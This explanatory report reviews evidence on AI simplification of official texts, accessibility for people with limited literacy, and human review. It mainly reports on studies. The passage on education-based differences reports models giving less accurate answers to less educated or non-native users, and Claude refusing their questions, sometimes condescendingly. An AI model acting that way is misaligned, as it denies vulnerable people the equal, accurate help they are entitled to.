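| Model judge | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 37% |
| Two-way entailment | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 67% |

BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that GOV.UK Chat also uses for its searches. It did even worse than plain word overlap, probably because words such as "must" and "may" occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. Entailment models estimate whether one sentence follows from another. Checking in both directions can reveal omissions, where the original no longer follows from the rewrite, and inventions, where the rewrite doesn't follow from the original.

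The model judge, from DeepSeek, gave identical sentences 10 out of 10 and unrelated ones about 1. It still gave the legally altered sentences an average of 6.7. Scores were lower when "must" became "may" (4.7) than when "may" became "must" (8.0). For a citizen, the second change can be just as harmful. If "you may send bank statements" becomes "you must send bank statements", a person who has none might give up on the claim.

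Part of the problem was the marking scheme, which deducted one point per error, so a reversed rule lowered the score little more than a clumsy term did. When Baral replaced the scheme with a bare instruction, the drop in the judge's scores rose from 42% to 69% of the distance. An agency that uses a model judge should therefore test the judge's instructions on texts with deliberate errors before relying on its scores.

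The entailment result is promising but may not carry over to real rewrites. Entailment models learn from many examples with negations and opposites, which resemble Baral's edits. He also didn't test harmless paraphrases, so the method might flag good rewrites too. He recommends using such scores only to decide which clauses a person should check first.

### The Dutch letters: a test of understanding

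A better way to test a rewrite is to ask people questions about it. Beks van Raaij and colleagues did this in early 2023 with Dutch government letters. They took the six letters that earlier researchers had found hardest to understand from a collection of 200 about finance and care. They simplified each letter in three ways: with a program that replaced jargon from a list, with an older kind of language model called RoBERTa, and with ChatGPT using GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

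A legal expert and a linguist then reviewed the results. The jargon program changed only about three words per letter, and some of its changes made no sense. It turned *mogelijk* (possible) into "monu", which is not a Dutch word, because its list gave *nu* (now) as a simpler term for *gelijk*. RoBERTa simplified so much that the meaning was lost, and many of its sentences were ungrammatical. One of its errors was replacing *besluit* (decision) with *antwoord* (answer). The experts found that ChatGPT's letters were linguistically correct and kept the important legal information.

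Relying on the automatic scores would have led the researchers to reject ChatGPT, the only system that worked. LiNT, a Dutch readability formula, put all six of RoBERTa's letters in its easiest category and rated four of ChatGPT's six as harder than the originals. The jargon program got nearly perfect scores for word overlap because it had barely changed the letters.

ChatGPT's earlier rewrites lost information, and the researchers tried several instructions before they found one that prevented this. They had it first turn the letter into bullet points, which kept all the important content, and then write an easy text from them. They also checked the contact details in every letter and corrected any that differed from the original. The results therefore come from a supervised process, and an agency that only pasted its letters into a chatbot might do worse.

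In the final test, 72 adults each read three letters, a random mix of originals and versions simplified by ChatGPT. They answered questions about what the letters meant and what they should do in certain situations. The share of correct answers was more than 20% higher for the simplified letters on questions about meaning, and 19% higher on questions about what to do. Readers of the simplified letters got over 90% right on both kinds of question. Their ratings of the letters' tone did not differ reliably.

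This is good evidence that the new letters were easier to understand. The legal expert and the linguist wrote questions with right and wrong answers, so a reader could not do well just by finding a letter pleasant. But the trial covered only three letters, and the researchers recruited whoever was available online. They suggest including more people with less education or with reading disabilities, who might benefit even more.

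### The Italian welfare pages: a test of preference

INPS, the Italian social security institute, ran a much larger test but mostly asked people which text they liked. The institute wants readers with a middle-school education to understand its pages. Its earlier manual rewriting had raised the texts' average score on Gulpease, an Italian readability formula, from 57 to 64.

The Gulpease formula is 89 + (300 × sentences − 10 × letters) ÷ words, so it depends only on the length of sentences and words. Cutting the average sentence from 20 words to just under 14 would add the same seven points without replacing any difficult words. The INPS team recognised that such scores were not enough, so it developed a new one, GULBERT, that combines readability with similarity of meaning, and then surveyed users.

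The OECD reports that 1,620 people took part in the comparison, but elsewhere in the same account it gives the number as "over 1,200". Participants preferred the model's text to the original in more than 70% of responses. They also rated it higher for fluency (by 14.1%), readability (13.5%), engagement (12.3%) and clarity (11.1%). The OECD also reports that users preferred the model's text to the human experts' versions, but it gives no figure for this and elsewhere says only that the model's preference rate was comparable to that of the human versions or even higher.

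Readers' preferences matter because people are more likely to finish a text they find clear. But like satisfaction with a chatbot, preference doesn't show that a text is accurate, since most readers can't tell when a rule is missing. If a survey offered the two rewrites of the Home Warmth Grant clause, many people would probably choose the bad one because it is shorter and warmer. Showing the original on the same screen would help only those who understood it, and the survey is being done because many people don't understand it.

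*AI vs. Human* (Russodivito, Ganfi and colleagues, 2024), an independent Italian study, compared how two linguists and four models simplified the same eight administrative documents, which contained 1,314 sentences. The linguists needed 15 and 23 hours. Both groups raised the Gulpease readability score from 44 to around 50, but the models changed far more of the text. On a measure of how many characters differ from the original, the linguists scored 29% and 36%, and the models between 49% and 55%.

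More changes don't necessarily mean more errors, but they give a reviewer more to check. The linguists could also introduce errors. One document required bidders for a contract to have a minimum annual *fatturato*, or turnover. GPT-4 kept the word, but one linguist wrote *guadagno*, which means earnings or profit, and put the official term in brackets. A company can have a large turnover and no profit, so without the brackets some eligible firms might not have bid.

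### Studies that looked for errors

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined errors in simplified texts. Together they suggest that omissions are the main problem, but they don't provide an error rate that an agency could rely on.

Beauchemin and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to simplify 297 clauses from official insurance forms in Quebec. They asked five law students to score how well each simplified clause kept its legal meaning. The students looked for hallucinations, omissions, contradictions of the original, and inconsistent terms, such as switching between "automobile" and "vehicle".

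Omissions were the most common problem. But the students often disagreed about how serious the problems were. Baral, who reanalysed their scores, found that three of them gave an average of 7.6 out of 10 and the other two an average of 4.3. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. The students saw each clause without the rest of the contract, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, if an agency asks one lawyer whether a rewrite is safe, another lawyer might give quite a different answer.

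*A Generative AI approach for creating and validating simplified versions of government documents* (Alves, Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested a GPT model and a Gemini model on 14 preliminary decisions from a state audit court in Brazil. Using five styles of instruction, the researchers produced 140 rewrites and scored them with 18 questions about plain language. Gemini scored highest for plain language, but a GPT version was best at keeping essential information. Both models often omitted critical information. When used to mark the rewrites, the models tended to overestimate how readable and understandable the texts were.

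A second Brazilian study shows how much an error count depends on the definition of an error. In *Simplifying Administrative Texts for Plain Language using LLM*, Holanda, Magalhães and colleagues had 11 models rewrite ten university notices from 2025. They checked all 110 results by hand and recorded hallucinations in 12, seven of them from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. But they recorded a hallucination only if the text was unintelligible, repeated the instructions or contained several paragraphs in English, so they would not have counted a fluent notice with the wrong closing date.

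The researchers showed five students and teachers two rewrites by Phi-4, a larger Microsoft model with no recorded hallucinations, and one teacher noticed a sentence with wrong information. The same teacher also found an error in an original notice after reading the simplified version, so rewriting a text can help an agency discover its own mistakes. Phi-3 had the best average Flesch score of all the models, although seven of its ten documents were broken.

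*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) reports a similar gap for Vietnamese law. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored high on accuracy, but its simplifications had many subtle and critical reasoning errors on closer reading. Grok-1's texts were more readable but less accurate on legal details.

The newest model named in these studies is Gemini 2.5, which Google has since replaced. It produced none of the broken documents in the Brazilian test, and current models probably produce very few. It is harder to say whether they also omit fewer conditions, because a model can write perfect Portuguese and still leave out details that matter to an applicant.

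Researchers who want to test newer models could use *LengClaro2023* (Agüera-Marco and Gonzalez-Dios, 2025), a Spanish-language dataset of seven important pages from Spain's Social Security website, on subjects such as the minimum income benefit and parental leave. Each page comes with two versions rewritten by hand, one following the suggestions of a writing tool called arText claro and the other following wider plain-language guidelines. Agüera-Marco and Gonzalez-Dios did not test any language models.

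The human versions are useful for comparison, but they are not a perfect standard. One original sentence, more than 150 words long, states that the monthly minimum income benefit may not exceed the difference between a guaranteed income and the person's pension. The version based on the writing tool states that the payment "will be" the difference. If the guaranteed income were €700 and the pension €500, the original would set a maximum of €200, whereas the rewrite seems to set the payment at €200. If this version were treated as the correct answer, a model would lose marks for keeping the original rule.

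A more useful study would first list every condition, exception, amount and deadline in the original. Lawyers would then check whether each was still present and correct in the new version, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. For example, a model might lose three conditions in 200 and the agency's own writers five. An agency could use figures like these to decide how much checking the rewrites need.

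### Simplexity: when the text is simpler than the law

A government may also leave out exceptions on purpose, because the full rule would overwhelm most readers. Blank and Osofsky (2017) named this practice in *Simplexity*. Simplexity occurs when a government explains the law as if it were simple, without mentioning the underlying complexity or changing the law to remove it. They studied the publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and found that these present disputed law as settled, add the agency's own interpretation, and leave out exceptions.

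Osofsky (2016), in *Smart Takes*, gives the example of a pizza shop owner who pays $6,000 to repair the plumbing after a flood, about twice the usual annual cost. The owner can't deduct the cost straight away if it counts as an "improvement". An IRS publication describes improvements as "generally major expenditures" and lists new plumbing as an example, so the owner would probably not claim the deduction. But the regulations contain no such test, and some of their examples suggest that the owner could deduct the cost.

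Blank and Osofsky mainly object that simplexity treats people unequally. A large company's tax adviser will read the regulations and ignore a simplification that costs the client money, while the owner of a pizza shop will probably follow it. The simplified rules also spread into training materials for tax professionals and into tax software, so even someone who pays for help may get the same wrong answer. Some simplifications favour the taxpayer, but people without advisers can't tell which ones do.

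Pressure to make the law look simpler can encourage agencies to oversimplify it. Cauble (2019) notes that the IRS might shorten its guidance by omitting details, caveats and exceptions. A model told to halve the length of a page could do the same much faster. If the page was already a simplification, a reviewer who compared the new version only with the old page would miss whatever the old page had left out.

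Chatbots and online questionnaires can make simplexity more persuasive. *Simplicity Lost* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) points out that automated guidance gives an instant answer that seems personal but omits the exceptions. Someone who has answered ten questions about their medical bills will probably assume that the result covers their case, whereas someone reading a general leaflet may wonder whether it does.

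The main reply is that an agency has no perfect alternative. In *The Uses and Abuses of Simplexity*, Zelenak (2017) agrees with Blank and Osofsky that some simplexity is inevitable when an agency explains very complex tax law to the public. A complete text also misinforms people if they can't understand it. In the Dutch trial, people who read the original official letters gave more wrong answers about what to do. Blank and Osofsky themselves cite evidence that complexity leads people to miss tax credits they are entitled to, such as the earned income tax credit for low-paid workers.

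This reply justifies simplification, but not every omission. The good rewrite of the Home Warmth Grant clause kept all the conditions and still scored 76 for readability. Much official text is hard to read because of how it is written, and an agency can fix that without leaving anything out. Simplicity and completeness conflict when a rule has dozens of exceptions. A writer can then ask whether leaving out a detail would change what some readers do. An exception that decides whether a person should apply belongs on the page, while the method for rounding the payment to the nearest penny can go behind a link.

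Blank and Osofsky suggest that the IRS mark where its explanations depart from the full law, and that an outside body such as Congress's audit office check the marks. The warnings would need to be specific. "Some exceptions apply" was no use to Margaret. "Different rules apply if you or your partner served abroad in the armed forces" is only slightly longer and would help the right people see that they should read on. A model could draft such warnings if staff gave it the regulations as well as the page.

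The most thorough solution is to simplify the law itself. In their 2022 article, Blank and Osofsky argue that the IRS relies on simplexity partly because Congress has not kept its commitment to simpler tax law. If the government dropped the residence condition from the Home Warmth Grant, the page would not have to explain the two-year rule or the armed forces exception. The grant would cost more, because people who had just arrived would also get it.

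## Whether people with limited literacy can use the result

A page can be clear and complete, like the good rewrite of the Home Warmth Grant clause, and still be too hard for some people to use. These people need different things, and a change that helps some of them does nothing for others, but discussions of accessibility often treat them as one group.

### Five groups with different needs

Many adults with weak reading skills speak the national language fluently. They have trouble with long texts, unfamiliar words and conditions spread across a document. Plain language and hearing the text read aloud both help them. An Easy Read version may leave out a condition that they would have understood.

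People with learning disabilities, which researchers outside Britain usually call intellectual disabilities, often find spoken language difficult too. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) cites research that 60% to 90% of them have trouble understanding and producing language, and up to 95% have reduced literacy. So reading a complicated rule aloud is unlikely to be enough. They may need fewer ideas at a time, pictures, and someone to go through the text with them.

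People who read official texts in a second language may need only an accurate translation. The translation should also give the official terms, because later forms and letters will use them.

Many people born deaf have a signed language, such as British Sign Language, as their first language, and written English is a second language with a different grammar. Some deaf people read it very well, while others need a signed video or an interpreter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Joint Linguistic and Technical Accessibility Improvement* (Bouillon, Gerlach and Rubino, 2025) describes a project at Geneva University that provides signed videos of web pages. An expert simplifies a page and checks the result with the page's authors and intended readers, and deaf translators then turn the simplified text into videos. Translators can't film a chatbot's answer in advance, because the chatbot produces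 it only when someone asks a question.

People with little digital experience may read very well and not need shorter sentences. A retired teacher who has never installed an app, for example, needs fewer steps, someone to show her, or a leaflet or phone line with the same information.

These groups overlap. An older migrant may read little in any language and have no smartphone, so a written translation inside an app would not help him.

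### Where a weak reader can get stuck

Suppose Margaret, who asked about the Home Warmth Grant, reads at Level 1 in the OECD's survey, the second-lowest band. To get the right answer from a chatbot, she has to do six things.

People with limited literacy have to find a chatbot before they can use it. For GOV.UK Chat, they have to hear about it, install the government's app, sign in and opt in, with text to read on every screen. The German Network for Health Literacy (DNGK, 2026) presented interviews with 15 people with intellectual disabilities about where they look for health information that is easy to understand. The interviewees mentioned television, teletext, magazines and conversations with doctors. A chatbot inside an app is very different from any of these, although the sample is tiny and the interviews took place in 2024.

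A person with limited literacy has to type a question. Language models usually handle misspelt words well, but the search that comes before the answer may not. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) cites earlier research in which typing errors substantially reduced the accuracy of search systems. People who find writing hard probably also write less, and a short question such as "warmth grant can i get it" leaves out their age and history.

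She has to know which of her circumstances matter. A confident reader might check the guidance first and learn that time abroad is important. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) examined answers about voting, including answers about a rule in Utah. The state asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check, compared with 4 of 36 when they asked broader questions about voting by post. People who already knew about the digits were therefore far more likely to learn about the exception.

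A person with limited literacy has to read the reply, which could be long, based on the verbosity figures from Majithia and colleagues. Claude 4.5 Haiku made 16.6 claims beyond those in the reference answer. If a typical reference answer states ten facts in about 85 words, Claude's reply would have about 220 words at the same length per claim. The most verbose replies included tables and repeated or loosely related information. Giving Claude three examples of GOV.UK-style answers only reduced the extra claims to 15.9.

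Health answers can be just as long. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Dysphonia Patient Education* tested questions about voice disorders and found that ChatGPT's replies averaged 248 words. The replies scored at first-year university level on a readability formula, whereas the American Medical Association recommends writing for 11- and 12-year-olds. Margaret could probably get through 220 words if the first sentence answered her question in her own words, but she would struggle if the third paragraph changed the answer.

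The reader has to notice any error. Someone who reads slowly, one sentence at a time, is less likely than a strong reader to compare sentences and notice that two contradict each other, or that a "no" at the top doesn't fit a condition further down.

To check a chatbot's answer, a person with limited literacy has to follow a link to the official page, which may be the text they were trying to avoid. Some chatbots don't offer the right link. States United Democracy Center (2026), an American organisation, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

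Small difficulties at each step add up. If a person has a 98% chance of managing each of the six steps, and the steps are independent, she has an 89% chance of completing all six. At 90% per step, her chance of completing all six falls to 53%. That chance depends only partly on the accuracy of the answer.

### How people make Easy Read, and why they test it

To produce an Easy Read document, the writer and the public body first choose the few points that readers most need, and the writer puts them into simple words and short sentences. An Australian comparison of formats, *Easy Read… Easy English… Plain Language?*, lists other usual features, such as large print, extra white space and sometimes explanations of hard words. People with learning disabilities then read the draft and explain what they think it means, and the writer changes whatever they misunderstood.

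Some guidance on Germany's equivalent, Leichte Sprache ("easy language"), makes testing part of the definition. *Vereinfachte Sprache*, advice from the Bavarian school platform mebis, allows the name Leichte Sprache only for a text that testers from the intended readership have completely understood.

Testing matters because a text can follow rules about sentence length and still be misunderstood. An Easy Read leaflet about the Home Warmth Grant might put a picture of a soldier beside the armed forces exception. Even if every sentence were short and correct, some readers would conclude that the grant was only for soldiers. A benefits expert might never notice this, but a tester could reveal it within a minute by saying who they thought the leaflet was for.

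A chatbot's live answer can't be Leichte Sprache in this sense, because no tester has read it. A chatbot can imitate the style, which may be useful, but a public body should not call the result Easy Read. Staff can use a model for a first draft and have testers read it before publication, as LV Selbsthilfe Berlin (2025), an association of self-help groups, recommends. The association warns that AI deals with only a few of the things that make a text understandable and does not produce finished Leichte Sprache.

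The evidence for Easy Read is thin. Wilson and colleagues found 29 studies of Easy Read health information, of which 14 dealt with whether it works. The number of participants with intellectual disabilities ranged from two to 60, with a median of seven. Most of the studies recruited whoever was available and had no baseline measurement or control group. The studies also mentioned 20 different guidance documents, so two leaflets called "Easy Read" may have little in common. Participants valued both the leaflets and help in going through them. Following the guidelines does not guarantee that people will understand a text, which is a reason to test each one with its readers, whether a person or a model wrote it.

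### What happens when real readers try simplified texts

Some studies conclude that a model makes texts more accessible without having anyone read them. *SimplifyMyText* (2025) scored rewritten Wikipedia sentences for reading ease and for similarity to human versions, and concluded that the models were "effectively enhancing accessibility for a wide range of audiences". The scores can't support this conclusion because they measure features of the wording, which don't show whether readers understand the text or whether a deadline in it is correct.

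Bouillon and colleagues came closer to real use by having models simplify two Geneva University web pages about complicated procedures, library loans and admission to a programme. They started with nine models, evaluated four more closely, and then had people with dyslexia judge pages simplified by the best one. They concluded that some models could make information more accessible, though results varied widely between models and instructions. The study covered only two pages. Its results also may not apply to people with learning disabilities, because people with dyslexia often have no difficulty with the ideas in a text.

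In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and Holzknecht, 2024), people with and without intellectual disabilities read German texts on a tablet, some in the original and some simplified by a person or by software. A Leichte Sprache summary from the Universität Zürich, apparently of the same study, reports 36 participants, half of them with learning difficulties.

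The software is now old, but the study's findings about measurement still apply. The researchers compared comprehension questions, difficulty ratings, response times and reading speed. For people with intellectual disabilities, comprehension questions were the most reliable measure. Asking these readers whether a text seems easy is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they understood. A preference survey like the one INPS ran in Italy would be especially weak evidence for this group.

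In a keynote at a workshop on AI and easy language, Maaß (2025), who directs a German research centre on the subject, drew a similar conclusion from the research as a whole. AI can produce texts that are easier than the originals, but these texts often fall short of human translators' standards, especially in accuracy and in following accessibility guidelines.

### Answers that get worse with the user's language

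A chatbot may also give less complete answers to the people who most need full information. The best recent evidence comes from the voting study by de la Fuente and colleagues, published in September 2026 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation.

The researchers asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were the kind that voters ask, such as whether they can vote by post. The other five contained false or misleading claims. For the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled correct answers from official sources. A model compared the chatbots' answers with these, and seven analysts then decided the marks. They marked an answer as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, be turned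 away or have a ballot rejected.

The chatbots answered 71% of the ordinary questions accurately and completely in English but only 55% in Spanish.

| Chatbot | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are estimates from the size of the fall that the study reports.

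Incomplete or unclear answers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gap between English and Spanish, while the share of outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity does not explain the missing conditions. Some chatbots also translated terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices. When the researchers asked in Spanish whether people could vote by post, 42% of answers were complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English.

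The cause is uncertain. De la Fuente told a news outlet that one possible reason was the smaller number of sources in Spanish, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. But the chatbots cited similar kinds of sources in both languages, and the report attributes the gap mostly to them leaving out information rather than lacking it. Their failure to search may be part of the problem, since only a third of answers without sources were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

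The gap nearly disappeared for questions that contained false claims, which the chatbots rejected in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. But one in six of the Spanish answers to these questions had no link to a source, compared with about 3% of the English ones, so Spanish speakers had less chance to check the answers.

The researchers chose states where rules had recently changed or caused disputes, so the chatbots might do better elsewhere. They asked each question once, and they tested five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which can behave differently from the public apps. With 150 ordinary questions per model in each language, chance could account for some of GPT-5.5's seven-point gap, but it can't plausibly explain the overall gap, which is based on 900 answers in each language and appears in all six models.

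Language models may perform worse in other languages than in Spanish. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three models on reading comprehension in 12 languages. Of the 36 combinations of model and language, only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian came close to human accuracy. Scores were consistently low in Greek and Japanese.

### Answers that vary with the user's apparent education

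It is harder to establish whether a chatbot treats less educated people worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 the same multiple-choice questions with different short biographies of the person asking. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy dropped most when the person was both less educated and a non-native speaker. On science questions the differences were smaller, and for GPT-4 the drop for less educated users was not statistically significant.

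Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It sometimes replied that the subject was outside their experience, even though it answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking.

These results are disturbing, but the models are old and the test was artificial. Language models wrote most of the biographies, some of which were caricatures. People asking about a grant also rarely begin by describing their schooling. A chatbot is more likely to infer something about them from how they write, and newer studies have tested this.

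Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect, using more than 24,000 answers from two small models. Refusals rose when the prompt stated that the user was Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. This suggests that stating an identity can have a different effect from writing in a dialect. The study doesn't overturn the earlier result, because it covered race and nationality, not education, and tested only single-sentence answers on sensitive topics.

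Zhou and colleagues directly tested whether fluency affects the replies people get. They used a model to translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of the versions to 34 models. The models did not repeat the spelling and grammar mistakes, but they gave somewhat worse replies to less fluent requests. A one-level improvement, out of four levels, in a single aspect of the writing, such as organisation or vocabulary, came with replies rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. These differences are modest. The requests were for writing tasks such as emails and summaries, so errors in factual answers about benefits could follow a different pattern.

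In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a new question to the end of each of about 8,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. Some questions asked whether someone in certain circumstances was eligible for a US benefit. Each question gave all the relevant facts, so the earlier conversation should have made no difference. Yet both models they tested gave significantly different answers depending on the user's ethnicity, gender or age. In some subjects, more than half the questions showed such a difference between groups.

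The study measured the consistency of answers but not their accuracy. With so many conversations, even a small shift can be statistically significant. But a person's right to a benefit should not depend at all on how she worded an earlier message. An agency can check whether wording affects the answers by repeatedly sending the same question in fluent English, in misspelt English and in translation.

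### What chatbots could make easier

Despite these problems, a chatbot can do several things a web page can't. If Margaret doesn't understand "resident", she can ask what it means, more than once if necessary, without admitting to anyone that she finds reading hard. A deaf person who can read English but can't use a telephone helpline can get an answer by text.

There is good evidence that rewording by a model can help readers in general. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified texts from six subject areas, including law and finance. Readers of the simplified texts rated them 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale, and the researchers concluded that models can make complex information easier to understand. This agrees with the smaller Dutch trial of government letters. Neither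 trial focused on people with limited literacy, who might benefit more from simpler wording or still find it too hard.

Translation is also valuable, even if imperfect. GPT-5.5's Spanish answers about voting were complete more often than most other chatbots' English answers. Such answers could be a considerable improvement for someone who would otherwise rely on a neighbour or a child to interpret.

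Speech may help more people with weak reading skills than any other approach, since many of them understand spoken language well. Most phones can turn speech into text and read a reply aloud. But speech recognition works less well for some varieties of English, as Haq and Saldías note. A 220-word reply is also harder to listen to than to skim, so a spoken answer needs to be shorter, with its main condition near the beginning. The review *Improving the health of people with intellectual disability* describes read-aloud aids and AI tools for writing Easy Read, but says they have not yet been rigorously tested.

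None of these studies followed people with limited literacy to the end of a real task, such as completing a claim correctly. Someone may understand an explanation of the grant and still be unable to find the form or work out which evidence to send.

### What accessibility rules require

Most rules for public websites refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard with three levels: A, AA and AAA. Governments usually require AA, which covers matters such as colour contrast, use without a mouse and compatibility with software that reads pages aloud to blind people. The criterion on reading level belongs to AAA. It requires an easier version or extra material, such as pictures, when a text demands more than a lower secondary education (about nine years of schooling). WCAG advises against requiring AAA for whole websites because some content cannot meet all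 the AAA criteria.

*Leichte Sprache im Gesetz und in anderen wichtigen Regelungen*, a guide, explains that many German states have laws directing authorities to write letters and information in Leichte Sprache (Easy Language).

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires about understanding |
|---|---|---|
| EU Web Accessibility Directive | Public bodies, for websites and apps | In practice WCAG AA, so no reading level |
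| European Accessibility Act | Mainly businesses, such as banks and online shops | For consumer banking, information no harder than upper-intermediate language (B2) |
| Laws in many German states | State and local authorities | Letters and information should be in Leichte Sprache |
| UK Equality Act | Public bodies and other service providers | Reasonable adjustments for disabled people |
| US disability rules for government websites | Federal, state and local government | WCAG AA, so no reading level |
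| US Plain Writing Act | Federal agencies | Plain wording in many documents, but courts cannot enforce it |

A chatbot could meet the usual technical standard while writing every answer for university graduates. A button marked "explain this more simply" might satisfy the AAA criterion on reading level, but that criterion doesn't require the simpler version to be correct. An auditor can test the contrast of a chatbot's buttons once, but a single test can't cover its wording, which changes with every answer.

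Disability law also leaves out many people who need help. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises a right to accessible information, and the Equality Act gives a woman with a learning disability grounds to ask for Easy Read. A man who reads poorly because he left school at 14 can't rely on either, because he has no disability, and neither can someone whose only difficulty is that the page is in her third language.

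### Why volunteers are a poor guide

The people who tested GOV.UK Chat had found it and decided to try it, and those in the app study had also installed unfinished software, so both groups had already completed steps at which others give up. An Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), found that 76% of people who don't use generative AI had received no training in language technology, compared with 51% of users. On a scale from −2 to 2 for how prepared they felt to use such technology, users averaged 0.23 and non-users −0.84.

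A pilot with too few weak readers can overstate how well a chatbot works for the public. Suppose a chatbot works for 90% of confident readers but only 50% of weak ones. If 18% of the public read poorly (roughly the share in England), it would work for 83% of people. But if only 3% of the pilot's volunteers read poorly, the pilot's success rate would be 89%. Recruiting more volunteers in the same proportions would reduce the margin of error but leave this overestimate in place.

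If weak readers are under-represented in a pilot, statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving them more weight. But the pilot would have to record how well each person reads, and the few weak readers who volunteer are probably more confident than those who don't. Usage records have a similar gap, because someone who opens the app, can't think how to word her question and closes it again leaves no answer for an assessor to mark.

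In a better test, researchers would recruit people through adult literacy classes, libraries, deaf clubs, migrant organisations and services for people with learning disabilities, and pay them for their time. They could randomly assign people to the chatbot, the ordinary web page or a phone call with an adviser, and give everyone the same situation to resolve. They would check whether each person reached the right conclusion and completed the next step, and count giving up as a failure. About 150 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 60% and 75% success, but researchers would need that many for each kind of user.

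## What human review catches, before and after publication

Readers can show a public body which sentences they misunderstand, but finding a wrong deadline takes someone who knows the rule. Official checks help before publication and, for live answers, after people have read them. But the evidence suggests reviewers miss more than most people would expect.

### A full review, step by step

Suppose a model drafts a leaflet about a fictional Home Warmth Grant. A full review would have six steps, because different people notice different mistakes.

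| Step | Error it can find | Error it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits expert compares the draft with the regulations | The armed forces exception is missing | A word that experts understand and readers don't |
| A content designer or translator checks the wording | "Two years" could mean any two years | A clear sentence that gives last year's rule |
| A lawyer considers what happens if someone acts on the text | "We will pay you" promises money that the department only may pay | A picture that confuses readers |
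| Intended readers explain what they think the text means | Readers think the grant is only for soldiers | A wrong deadline |
| A named person approves the final version | Somebody changed a sentence after the expert's check | An error that all the earlier reviewers missed |
| Someone rechecks the text on a set date | The age limit has gone up | A change that takes effect between two rechecks |

The named person takes responsibility for the text, which in the EU can also affect whether it needs a label as AI-written.

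*Leichte Sprache* (2025), a guide from Switzerland's federal office for the equality of people with disabilities (EBGB), describes a procedure with several of these steps. It is for public bodies that commission texts in Leichte Sprache, the German equivalent of Easy Read. The public body marks the important passages in the original, sends it to a translator and checks the content of the draft. People from the intended readership then test the draft, and the translator revises whatever they misunderstood. In one test, readers took the word *Urne* to mean a funeral urn, when it meant a ballot box.

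The guide recommends reader tests above all for texts that affect people's health or legal position. According to the guide, time pressure sometimes rules them out, and testing a selection can be enough when there are many texts on one subject. It doesn't set a date for rechecking. The content check comes before the readers' corrections, so a public body that follows the steps in order could publish a sentence that no expert has seen in its final form. The guide forbids changes of substance at that stage, but someone still has to notice any that are made by mistake.

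A June 2026 version, PHBern's *Leichte Sprache* (2026), adds a rule that public bodies may not put the official Leichte Sprache symbol on purely AI-generated text.

Staff in the Canton of Zurich have used a simplification tool, *Simply simplify language*, on thousands of texts. Its documentation warns that models often make subtle errors and that staff must always check the tool's output, which is only a draft. It also calls testing with the intended readers crucial. The tool can send a text to eight models at once and return eight drafts, which could help a reviewer notice if one gives the deadline as 5 April and the other seven give 4 April. But all eight could leave out the same exception. The canton's official catalogue entry, *Sprache vereinfachen*, rules out sensitive or confidential texts, so the tool is unsuitable for most letters about a person's own claim.

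The two Swiss sources also show that the model accounts for little of the cost. The canton estimated that drafting 100 standard pages with a model cost between 0.5 and 5 francs in April 2025. EBGB tells public bodies to expect to pay 150 to 300 francs per page for professional translation with a reader test, or 15,000 to 30,000 francs for 100 pages. An agency that uses a model therefore saves money almost entirely by cutting human work, which includes checking.

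### Editors and experts find different errors

In *AI-Assisted Plain Language Translation in Health Communication*, Ballwieser, Hörner and colleagues measured this kind of review, including how long it took, at the German health magazine Apotheken Umschau. They trained two models on the magazine's plain-language articles, then tested them on 12 health texts. An editor corrected each draft, and a medical expert then checked it.

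With the weaker model, editors caught about 50 content errors and needed the medical expert for about 10 more. With the better model, they caught about 20 and needed the expert for about 11. So the better model made far fewer errors that an editor could spot, but about as many that needed an expert. These are small numbers from one trial. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an agency whose drafts have improved will still need the expert check about as much as before.

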